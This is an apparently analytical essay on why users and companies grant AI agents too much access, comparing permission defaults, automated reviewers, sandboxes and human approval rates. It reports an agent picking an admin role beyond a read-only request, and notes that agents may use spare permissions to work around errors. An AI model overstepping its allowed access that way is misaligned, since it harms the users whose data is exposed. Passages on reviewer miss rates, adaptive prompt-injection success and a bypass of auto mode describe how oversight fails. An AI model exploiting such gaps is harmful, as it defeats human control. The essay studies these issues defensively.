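In 2019, a former Amazon employee stole the data of about 106 million customers of the American bank Capital One. The bank kept the data on Amazon's cloud behind a firewall, a program that filters incoming web traffic. The firewall was misconfigured, and the attacker tricked it into sending a request on the attacker's behalf, a technique called server-side request forgery. The request went to Amazon's metadata service, which gives programs on a server the credentials for their assigned role. The service returned the firewall's credentials, which let the attacker do anything the firewall could.

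According to Poston (2019), in *Lessons learned*, the firewall had permission to read every stored file. The stolen data included 140,000 US Social Security numbers, a million Canadian social insurance numbers and details of 80,000 linked bank accounts. A filter for web traffic has no obvious need to read such files. With a narrower role, the same configuration mistake would have exposed far less.

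Amazon told Senator Ron Wyden that the permissions Capital One had set were "likely broader than intended" (Stella, 2019, *A technical analysis of the Capital One cloud misconfiguration breach*). Amazon had an interest in saying so, since the credentials had come from its own metadata service. But an MIT Sloan case study also found it very likely that the bank's access controls were insufficient, and concluded that regular reviews could have prevented the breach, according to Dark Reading's *Capital One Breach Conviction Exposes Scale of Cloud Entitlement Risk*.

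The Capital One case can fit the economic explanation because the person who made the access decision probably bore almost none of the loss. The bank itself had a lot to lose, and a US bank regulator later fined it $80 million, according to Forensic Legibility. If bearing the loss makes people careful, the bank should have been careful. But engineers write access policies, and whoever gave the firewall its role was unlikely to pay any of the fine.

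That reply has some merit, but Amazon's phrase "broader than intended" suggests a simpler possibility. Someone may have made a mistake in a complicated system without weighing the choice at all.

Companies' behavior afterwards raises a similar doubt. In 2019, Amazon released a second version of the metadata service that makes this kind of theft harder, but customers got the full protection only if they switched off the old version. Datadog found that by September 2024 they had done so on 32% of servers. Yet 70% of servers had used only the new version in the previous two weeks, so customers could apparently have switched off the old one on roughly another 38% without disrupting anything.

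Fear of causing an outage can't fully explain this neglect unless the engineers didn't know the change was safe. Finding out takes time and brings them little benefit, so a defender of the economic explanation can still call the neglect rational. But it also looks like plain inertia, and the economic explanation is much less informative if every failure to act can be put down to some hidden burden.

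### Companies that deploy agents

An employee's unused permissions pass to any agent that works under her account. Oso cites research by CyberArk, another seller of access controls, in which 45% of enterprises applied the same privileged access controls to agents as to people. An employee has limited time and usually doesn't know about her unused permissions, but an agent may try all of them while trying to get around an error.

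Many companies have nonetheless given agents more freedom first and planned to restrict them later. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 people who make IT and security decisions. Seventy percent said their organisations now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. About a quarter had found AI accessing data it shouldn't have. Similar proportions of respondents reported connections to systems without security approval, or actions that nobody had approved.

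Most respondents also agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when asked for their two main controls, only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least common answer. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that companies put this off because it is hard to say what a new agent should be allowed to do, and "no one wants to ...". They decide to lock the agent down once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

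This is the cloud engineer's problem again. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The survey recorded what companies did, and the account of why they did it comes from an executive whose company sells security products. Some of the 70% may have dropped human approval because better models made it unnecessary. A control outside the top two may also have ranked third for many respondents.

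Nandakumara argued that the business leader who approves an agent should be responsible for the outcome, and that the security team ends up responsible when nobody else is named. When that happens, the person who wants the agent has a small s in the model. He added that Britain's senior managers regime and the Australian financial regulator APRA both expect a named person to be accountable for what AI does. If the economic explanation is right, financial firms under these rules should eventually give their agents narrower access than similar firms elsewhere.

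### Would people take more care if the loss were theirs?

Phones offer a partial test of that prediction, because much of the data on a phone concerns only its owner, who bears most of the harm if an app misuses that data. Yet phone users also appear to have granted some permissions too freely despite the risk to themselves, even in the study by Cao and colleagues, where they could refuse permissions one at a time.

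A mistaken belief about risk could produce the same behaviour. Suppose the user in the example above would bear the entire $200,000 loss but thinks its yearly chance is 0.1% when it is really 1%. She calculates an expected loss of $200, sees a gain of $300 and makes the grant, though her true expected loss is $2,000. She needs better information, and raising her liability would do nothing because she already bears the whole loss.

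Present bias, the tendency to underweight later costs, is another possible explanation. If the user bears 20% of the loss, her expected loss is $400 and she should choose the narrow grant. But if she counts each dollar of future loss as only 70 cents, the $400 feels like $280 and she still makes the broad grant, so a liability rule designed for someone without present bias would not change her choice.

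Herley argued that users often judge risk better than the experts, who dwell on the worst case. When 0.37% of people fall victim each year, the worst case is about 270 times as bad as the average. Users who ignore the warnings and come to no harm have learned something true about the average. This argument is fair for passwords and phishing, which people had lived with for years, but much weaker for agents. Agent products are new and their abilities keep changing, so users can infer little about the next year from a year without trouble. Herley also insisted that nobody should design security advice without an estimate of how many people fall victim, and for agents that estimate hardly exists.

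The best evidence for the economic explanation may be that the same engineers who leave access keys in place for years take care to prevent outages. Their colleagues will blame them for an outage but probably not for spare permissions. Tiredness doesn't explain this difference in care very well, but present bias might, since an outage happens today and a breach might happen in three years.

An experiment could separate these causes by giving people the same choice and the same information, and varying only who bears the loss if something goes wrong. A company that just wants to reduce overgranting could charge each team monthly for permissions its agents hold but don't use. Teams would bear that cost themselves and soon, so the charge should help whether the cause is externality or present bias. It would work only where the platform offers a narrower permission to switch to.

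## View three: platforms decide by scopes, friction and starting settings

Sometimes a platform offers no narrower permission. Suppose a slide-making agent shows an employee two buttons, "Allow all" and "Cancel". Even if she reads every word and would bear the whole loss herself, she can't give the agent access to her documents without also giving it access to her mailbox. Supporters of the third explanation of overgranting start from cases like this. They argue that users choose from options someone else set, and that those options influence what agents can access more than users' attention or incentives do.

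Since 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has urged software makers to ship products that are secure by default, so that customers are protected unless they deliberately weaken the settings. Some data-protection scholars take a similar view of privacy. The American law professor Woodrow Hartzog, for instance, argues that a product's design steers people before they consent to anything, so the law should regulate design. Other researchers study "dark patterns", which are interfaces that companies use to steer users against their own interests. Harry Brignull, the British designer who coined the term, used the name "roach motel" for a service that is easy to get into and hard to leave.

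Not all of them assume bad intentions, since a company can cause overgranting as easily through carelessness as on purpose. But they all predict that a platform can change what users grant without changing how tired those users are or what they stand to lose.

Claude Code's starting setting changed in 2026. In March it asked before every file change and command, a default that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described as "purposefully conservative". From 14 August, new sessions on the main subscription plans started in auto mode, which uses an automated reviewer, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By November, Anthropic had extended this to every plan. A subscriber who never opened the settings saw one notice, and from then on a model approved the commands she used to approve herself. She didn't choose this in any ordinary sense, though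 whether it made her less safe depends on how good the reviewer is.

### How a platform shapes a grant

The more finely a platform divides access, the less a user has to grant. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives a sample Codex profile that lets the agent write in two project folders but not open files ending in ".env", where developers often keep passwords. The agent may contact GitHub but not a named tracking site. A developer with this much control can limit the agent to roughly the access the job needs.

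Other permissions are broader than they look. A developer might let Claude Code run any Python command without asking, because her project is written in Python. But a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, and Anthropic considers rules like this essentially the same as allowing every command.

Finer scopes also have a drawback, because someone who must decide on dozens of separate permissions may well tick them all. MiniScope, a research system, handles this by using an optimisation program to find the smallest set of privileges the agent needs.

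Even when a platform divides access finely, it may bundle the parts together. A Codex user who is tired of prompts can turn them off and keep the sandbox. But OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also lists a flag, nicknamed "yolo", that turns off the prompts. A user who chooses it only for that reason loses the sandbox too and switches web search from a stored index to live pages, which are more likely to expose the agent to planted instructions. When TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* tested OpenAI's desktop agent, a single option let it use any app on the computer. That option didn't change the approval settings, so the agent was still supposed to ask before doing anything critical.

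Platforms also decide how many steps each choice takes. In Claude Code's Manual mode, where the user approves most actions, the prompt for a shell command can include the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Choosing it ends the prompts and takes about as much effort as approving one command. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes another answer, "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code has also shown some users who had chosen a different starting mode a one-time offer to switch to auto mode. Declining leaves their setting unchanged.

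Extra steps can also protect users. OpenAI says the wider modes don't appear in the ChatGPT desktop app's permissions menu until the user enables them in the settings. Claude Code leaves bypass mode out of its keyboard shortcut unless the user has made it available. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, has a more even-handed design, in which refusing permanently takes no more effort than allowing permanently. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) shows an example card with four choices: allow once, deny once, create an allow rule and create a deny rule.

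Finally, the platform decides what happens if the user does nothing. It chooses the starting settings and what to do when a request for approval gets no answer. A platform can block the action, which engineers call failing closed. Codex does this if its automated reviewer times out, and Claude Code does it if Anthropic's server was supposed to review the action but returns no verdict.

Platforms can also vary the default with the circumstances. Codex recommends letting the agent edit files when a user starts it in a folder under version control, which keeps a history of changes. In other folders it recommends read-only access, presumably because mistakes would be harder to undo. Anthropic starts Claude Code in Manual mode for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, so the company could evidently have kept that default for everyone.

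Others besides the platform sometimes decide which options users have. Employers can remove options. OpenAI, for example, doesn't let its own staff run Codex outside the sandbox. With an open-source agent such as OpenClaw, whoever deploys it can add controls. OpenAI runs persistent agents of this kind with Codex's sandbox and automated review. An individual who installs one at home has no security team to add such controls for her.

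### What users can set for themselves

Michael and Roesner examined how far users can define their own permission options in research systems and commercial products. Between April and early June 2026, they gathered 30 proposals by following citations from influential papers, and kept the 21 that described a concrete way for individual users to set an agent's permissions. For each one, they recorded how the user states a policy, how the system turns it into rules and how it enforces them.

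Twelve of the 21 systems are designed to save the user effort. Six let her write a policy in ordinary language, such as "never send my passport details to anyone but an airline". Five predict a policy from her request or from what the agent is doing, instead of asking her for one. The twelfth is the system by Wu and colleagues, which predicts her answers.

Twelve of the 21 systems, including some of those already mentioned, enforce policies deterministically, so the same action under the same rule always gets the same result. That isn't guaranteed when a language model reviews the action. Eleven base their policies on formal methods, such as labels that stop private data from flowing to public places. None of the 21 fully combines low effort, formal rules and deterministic enforcement, although Michael and Roesner think this is achievable. PRUDENTIA, one of the two that come closest, falls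 short because users must make decisions on every query.

Only six of the systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Some others learn from users' approvals but don't let users undo what the system has learned.

Michael and Roesner then tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They set up new accounts, connected a Gmail account or a local folder where they could, and gave each agent tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under every available setting, then revoked the permission and tried again.

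ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode prompted users most consistently. It required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. Agent mode had no permission settings, so ChatGPT users got either a prompt for every such action or no prompts at all, depending on the mode they chose.

The Claude chatbot's menu offers "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked", but "Needs approval" let through an email draft without prompting the user. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. Codex users could switch the automated reviewer on or off only for the whole session, so they couldn't, for example, let it approve file edits while deciding about email themselves.

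Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, came closest to Brignull's roach motel. After a user let it read or delete files in a folder, she couldn't revoke that permission within the app. A new session started without the permission, but the old session stayed in the app's history and still had the permission if she reopened it. As far as the researchers could tell, the only ways to revoke it permanently were to use the operating system's own controls, where these existed, or to uninstall the app. They did not suggest that Anthropic had done this on purpose.

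Michael and Roesner concluded that commercial agents tend to offer either control with constant prompts or convenience with little control. They warned that frequent prompts can give a false appearance of control. Their study supports the claim that platforms offer poor options, but it didn't measure how much access people granted, so it can't show that better options would reduce overgranting. It covered only two companies, but they cite Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, which found similar problems, including coarse permissions and missing or deceptive ways to revoke them.

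### Starting settings in 2026

The table compares what a new individual user gets by default. The rows for Claude Code, Codex, Kiro and the ChatGPT desktop app are based on their makers' descriptions, and the other four are based on Michael and Roesner's tests. All dates are in 2026.

| Product | Reach on first use | What triggers a prompt | Sandbox | How to widen | How to narrow or revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
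| Claude Code, coding agent (Anthropic), November | Commands and edits, subject to an automated reviewer | "Ask" rules, or repeated blocks by the reviewer | Off until the user turns it on | Start in bypass mode with a flag | Switch to Manual with a keyboard shortcut, or add deny rules |
| Codex, coding agent (OpenAI), June | Reads files, edits and runs commands in the project folder, no network | Edits outside the folder, network use, destructive connector actions | On | Allow network access in a settings file, or remove the sandbox with a flag | Switch to read-only |
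| Kiro, coding agent (Amazon), November | Many actions need approval first | Many edits and commands, unless a rule covers them | Optional on the user's computer, on in the web version | Add allow rules, turn on the automated reviewer, or trust all tools | Add "deny" or "always ask" rules |
| ChatGPT app, desktop agent (OpenAI), September | Reads and edits files in its workspace, runs routine commands | Internet use, or going outside the workspace | On | Enable a wider mode in settings, then select it | Select "Ask for approval" |
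| Claude Cowork, desktop agent (Anthropic), May–June | A folder the user grants | Access to a folder, or deleting files in it | Not tested | Grant permission when asked | No control found in the app |
| ChatGPT agent mode, browser agent (OpenAI), May–June | A remote browser, including Gmail | Nothing | Browser runs remotely | No setting found | No setting found |
| Claude, chatbot with connectors (Anthropic), May–June | An account the user connects | Actions marked "Needs approval", with exceptions | Not tested | Choose "Always allow" | Choose "Blocked", or disconnect the account |
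| ChatGPT, chatbot with connectors (OpenAI), May–June | An account the user connects | Every action that a permission covers | Not tested | No setting found | Disconnect the account |

The rows for Cowork and the chatbot may already be out of date, because Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for its Pro, Max and Team subscribers. According to Bolin's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (2026), Codex was still enforcing limits on files and network access in November. But by then OpenAI had removed the "untrusted" policy from its menu, under which Codex ran only known-safe reading commands without asking. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) explains that users who relied on this policy for a human check on changes inside the sandbox now have to write their own rules, command by command.

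The protection a sandbox gives when turned on also varies. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands, so the agent's file tools and MCP connectors run outside it even after the user turns it on.

The three coding agents do much the same job, but their makers chose different defaults. Anthropic relies on an automated reviewer, OpenAI on a sandbox and Amazon on the user's approval. A developer who accepts the defaults will give her agent different access depending on which product she installs. This counts against the idea that the work determines how much access an agent gets.

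Users' preferences still matter to some extent, because users also choose the platform, and someone who hates prompts may pick a product without them. But few people compare permission settings before subscribing, and employers often choose for their staff. A platform can also change its defaults after someone has picked it, as Anthropic did in August.

### When strict defaults backfire

Critics of secure defaults object that strict ones can make users less safe, because users get fed up and turn the protection off. Giri and Raina give the example of asking Kiro to fix a failing test. Kiro would stop for approval before running the tests, before editing the file and before rerunning the tests. Each prompt made sense individually, but after enough of them, many users turned on "trust-all-tools", which let Kiro run its tools without asking. Claude Code users did something similar, and by mid-2026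 a quarter of its interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

We can calculate when this objection succeeds. Let d be the yearly chance of serious harm for a user who keeps the default, b the chance for one who switches to bypass mode, and q the share who switch. The average risk is then (1 − q) × d + q × b.

In an invented example, bypass mode carries a 4% risk. A strict default carries a 0.2% risk, but 25% of users abandon it for bypass mode, so the average risk is 1.15%. A milder default carries a 0.5% risk, and only 5% of users abandon it, so the average is 0.675%. The milder default is safer overall, even though it is more than twice as risky for anyone who keeps it. The strict default would be safer overall only if fewer than 12.5% of users abandoned it.

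Cautious users who would have put up with the prompts are worse off, because their risk rises from 0.2% to 0.5% unless they notice the change and reverse it. The calculation assumes that the default causes people to switch, but some people who use bypass mode run their agents in isolated containers, where it is less dangerous, and would have chosen it anyway.

Supporters of secure defaults can accept the arithmetic and reply that it shows a badly chosen default. An agent that asks before every action has little autonomy, but it may have very wide reach once the user says yes. Codex's default does nearly the reverse, letting the agent run a test inside the project folder without approval but requiring approval to contact the internet. The user can do most routine work without interruption while keeping the boundary that limits the damage, so she has less reason to remove it.

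They can also blame the alternatives a platform offers to a strict setting. Until November, a Kiro user who was tired of approving actions had to write her own permission rules or turn approvals off. Some people will remove all protection if that is the only easy way out of a strict setting, so a platform can keep more of them protected by offering an intermediate step. Codex users, for example, can hand approvals to an automated reviewer without loosening the sandbox, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains.

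The reply works less well for agents that constantly need things outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because the user has to configure each new capability. OpenAI has complained that productivity falls a lot when agents must keep stopping for permission to fetch a web page. A developer whose agent downloads software all day may turn off a sandbox as readily as she would turn off permission prompts.

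The reply could also become an excuse, because if supporters dismiss every default that people abandon as badly chosen, no evidence could count against secure defaults. Supporters need to say in advance which design they expect people to keep.

Kiro offers a rough test of whether people grant too much access because they lack a middle option. In November, Amazon added an automated reviewer but left it off by default, so the starting setting did not change. Giri and Raina found that 13.4% of interactive sessions in Kiro's command-line version started with "trust-all-tools" on during a sample week. If people were using that setting mainly because they had no convenient alternative, the share should now fall.

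## View four: agents need wide access, and prompts are the wrong safeguard

Some people turn off the prompts in Kiro or Claude Code because they want an agent that finishes a job while they do something else, not because the default is badly chosen. They think the access the agent needs is worth the risk. Many programmers agree with them, as do the companies that build coding agents, which profit when people use agents more. They argue that "overgranting" is often the wrong word, because it implies that users made a mistake by granting access that agents need. Instead of prompts, they would rely on software that reviews the agent's actions and on technical limits to the damage it can do.

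### The value of an agent that doesn't ask

Simon Willison is the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that plant instructions in the content a language model reads. In *Living dangerously with Claude* (2025), he told programmers that they should always use Claude Code's bypass mode, and then that they should never use it. In favour of the mode, he said that an agent without permission prompts feels like "a completely different product". He told Claude Code to get a text-recognition model running on a machine that made this difficult. It took 40 minutes and three more instructions, while he had breakfast and worked on other things. He finished three such projects in 48 hours, none of which had been a priority.

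Herley-style estimates include the seconds a user spends reading a prompt but not the time the agent spends waiting for an answer. If a user starts a long job at six in the evening and the agent stops for permission five minutes later, it may still be waiting at nine the next morning. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it acknowledged that under its cautious default "you can't kick off a large task and walk away".

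Because an agent's needs are hard to predict, supporters also defend permissions that are rarely used. Wu and colleagues explain that an agent can use only the tools and data it knows about, so developers often give agents unrestricted access, including access a task turns out not to need. Wu and colleagues consider this a violation of least privilege, but a supporter of wide access would see the unused permissions as a reserve. Suppose an agent has ten spare permissions, each with a 5% chance of being needed in any one task. An auditor will find each permission unused in about 95% of tasks. But if the user withholds all ten, about 40% of tasks will run into a missing permission (1 − 0.95¹⁰, if the needs are independent). The user might still accept the stalled tasks to keep an agent from being able to delete her mailbox.

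A third argument is that the right amount of access changes as agents improve. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have refused without hesitation a year earlier. It argues that better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the potential damage has grown with the access. As agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, users also give up more by not using them. In the model of the user's choice, v has risen and p has fallen, so a grant that was once excessive may now be worthwhile even though L is larger. The same reasoning can also rule out a grant, as in April 2026, when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it judged the potential damage too high.

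The best-known estimate of the benefit comes from Anthropic, which found that auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes sent for review). But keen users probably adopt new features first, and they might have submitted more anyway. The count also doesn't measure how useful the pull requests were.

### How experienced users supervise agents

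If prompts are a poor safeguard, people who know agents well should rely on them less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, in Claude Code and in other companies' software that runs on Claude. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

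Fatigue could produce the same rise, but users who had just stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt the agent less. Experienced users interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic concluded that users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

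The interruptions are weaker evidence of safety oversight than they appear. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for them, and the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic did not list dangerous-looking actions as a reason. It also reported the two trends separately, so the people who interrupt more may not be the ones who turned approval off. The data on experience cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted agents more from the start.

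Anthropic also claimed that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than people give them. A typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic inferred that better models were not the only cause. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

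This is decent evidence that agents could finish more work unsupervised, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. But none of these figures measures how often agents with more freedom would do damage. They also cover how independently agents work, not how much they can access, so they don't show whether users had connected more accounts than they needed.

In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents in other companies' software, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic warned that a rule requiring human approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic would benefit if there were no approval rule, but its point about complex tasks is reasonable, because a job with hundreds of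 steps would need hundreds of approvals.

### How an automated reviewer decides

The makers' main replacement for the prompt is the automated reviewer. In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic documented it in November 2026, an action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code checks the standing rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule usually lets the action run. Claude Code sets aside allow rules that are broad enough to cover almost any command.
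2. If no rule settles the matter, Claude Code lets the agent read files and make most edits inside the project folder. The first time the agent tries to read a file elsewhere, Claude Code asks the user.
3. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks the action.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude gets a reason and can look for another route.
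5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once she approves the action in question.

The classifier decides whether the user authorised the agent's next action, and a general request doesn't count as authorisation. In an example from Anthropic, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. A force-push overwrites the shared history of a project's code. Some rules hold whatever the user says. The built-in one blocks sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

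A classifier that reviews an agent's actions can sometimes stop the agent from granting too much access. Anthropic describes a case where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the web pages it has read. Anthropic's engineers left these out so that Claude couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision and hostile text couldn't reach it directly. A separate filter checks incoming content for planted instructions and warns Claude about them. By contrast, the reviewer in the Cursor code editor can open files before deciding. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with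 Auto-review* that it needs to do this because the safety of a command that runs a script can depend on what the script contains. This gives Cursor's reviewer more information, but also exposes it to text that may be hostile.

Automated review greatly reduces interruptions. Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with this reviewer, which approves around 99% of the actions it checks.

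The reviewer should be judged by how many harmful actions it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks, because a careless reviewer could also approve 99% of actions. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate among its own users as a sign that many click without reading. In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. The engineers wrote that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

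Anthropic has since improved the classifier. The British safety company Apollo Research tested it against artificial attacks, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after changes. These attacks were harsher than anything in normal use, so these rates can't be compared with the earlier 17%.

### Predicting what the user would choose

Claude Code's classifier checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user asked for it. Wu and colleagues built a model that instead predicts how the user would answer a permission prompt.

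The 205 people whose answers trained it imagined they were teaching a personal assistant. In 20 scenarios, each person chose whether to always share data, share it once, refuse once or always refuse. A quarter of the scenarios included data that the task didn't need. Oversharing was the more common error, with 97% of participants sharing unnecessary data at least once and 91.1% withholding necessary data at least once. They were more careful with sensitive data, withholding Social Security numbers in 46% of the cases where the task required them.

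Some people became more cautious when the agent made mistakes. In scenarios where the agent asked only for necessary data, 17.2% of participants never chose "always share", and this rose to 25.6% in scenarios where it also asked for something unnecessary. This partly supports the case for wide access, because it suggests that people adjust their trust to how well an agent performs. But participants noticed only some of the mistakes, and when they wrongly believed that data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time.

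The model's 85.1% accuracy is only about 16 percentage points higher than a program would get by approving every request, because about 69% of the decisions used to test it were approvals. The model also approved 15.2% of the requests that users had refused. When Wu and colleagues counted only the predictions it was most confident about, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered just 26% of requests, and users would have to decide the rest themselves.

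Even a perfect predictor would copy the participants' oversharing, which was common despite warnings. The researchers present the model as a proof of concept and still consider permissions essential, so they support automation but not unrestricted access.

### What a sandbox adds

A sandbox's limits don't depend on a reviewer judging each action correctly. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the operating system enforces the limits of Claude Code's sandbox, including on any program that the agent's commands start. The agent can change files only in its working folder, and its internet traffic has to pass through a controlled connection.

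In the model of the user's choice, a reviewer lowers p and a sandbox mainly lowers L. The broad grant in the earlier example is worth $300 a year and carries a 1% chance of a $200,000 loss, for an expected loss of $2,000. If a reviewer prevented 83% of the harm, matching the share of cases it caught in Anthropic's small test, the expected loss would fall to $340, still more than the grant is worth. If a sandbox instead limited the possible loss to $10,000, the expected loss would fall to $100. With both, it would be $17, provided the reviewer works equally well inside the sandbox.

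Sandboxes can also replace many prompts. Anthropic found that Claude Code's sandbox cut them by 84%. But a sandbox can't stop the agent from deleting the wrong file in its folder. Data can also leave through any outside service the agent is allowed to contact, so the list of permitted services needs as much care as any other grant.

Supporters of wide access who recommend a sandbox concede that an agent's reach should have firm limits, and they defend its autonomy within those limits. Willison's breakfast project, for instance, ran in a fresh container on a separate machine, and he noted that most of his code was public anyway. The agent had a great deal of autonomy but could reach little worth stealing. His experience is a good argument against constant prompts, but it gives little support to the Vercel employee's "Allow All".

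The case for wide access is stronger for coding agents than for assistants that handle mail. A coding agent can often work on a copy of a project that contains no passwords. A mail assistant is useless without access to the mailbox, which is also what an attacker wants.

### Willison's objection and the makers' reply

When Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for most subscribers, Willison agreed that it was better than asking people to approve actions all day. But he pointed out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's comparison with human reviewers. He was more worried about prompt injection, and wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims to have dealt with it.

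A reviewer's miss rate matters differently for attacks than for accidents, because an attacker can keep trying until something works, while an agent that makes an honest mistake isn't looking for a gap in its reviewer. Anthropic reported that on one prompt-injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. This is why Willison distrusts AI-based protection, whose decisions can vary, and prefers a sandbox that applies the same limits every time.

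Anthropic's reply rests partly on a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Anthropic reported that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But the attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If we treat each scenario as one independent trial, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. We also can't learn much about the reviewer from this test, because the latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks even in bypass mode. Still, users benefit from that resistance whether it comes from the reviewer or the model.

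Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that got past auto mode. Willison concluded that agents at risk of attack need a sandbox. According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was a best-effort convenience and that isolation was the real boundary. Anthropic's engineers had already written in May that auto mode was no substitute for a sandbox, and the August announcement had recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

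Willison and Anthropic's engineers largely agree that a sandbox is valuable. But Willison wants coding agents to run in one by default, while Claude Code starts with the reviewer on and the sandbox off.

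## Do users stop harmful actions when asked?

Willison and Anthropic disagree about what should replace the approval prompt, but both believe that most people click through it. Approval rates seem to support them. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August it reported 97%. In a week of command-line sessions with Amazon's Kiro, Giri and Raina found that users approved 97.1% of requests. Kiro asked for approval before only 15.8% of its actions, so users refused about one in every 220 of all the actions.

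### What an approval rate leaves open

A high approval rate could come from careless users or from careful users of an agent that seldom does anything wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. A user who always judged correctly would refuse those five and approve the other 995, or 99.5%. A user who approves 97% refuses 30 requests, which could include all five harmful ones or none. If she picked those 30 at random, she would stop only 3% of the harmful requests on average.

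OpenAI's automated reviewer approves an even higher share of actions than people do. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its work with a snapshot in which it allowed 713 of 720 actions, a rate that boredom can't explain.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action, according to Anthropic. So they are willing to say no. But plans are written in ordinary language, and rejecting one may just mean asking for a better version. Claude's plans may also be wrong more often than its commands. The contrast suggests that users pay attention to whether the agent is doing the right job, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a dangerous command. Testing that requires a request that researchers know is harmful.

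### A planted command

Anthropic ran that test on 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

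The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

People would have added very little as a second check on the reviewer. If either could have stopped a command, the number stopped would have risen from 937 to 943. Testers caught only 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed, which is below their average rate, so those commands tended to be harder for people to catch too.

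The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence so far that people tire of agents' prompts, as we would expect from the phone and browser studies. But if the planted command didn't appear at a random point, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been people who clicked through prompts quickly from the start.

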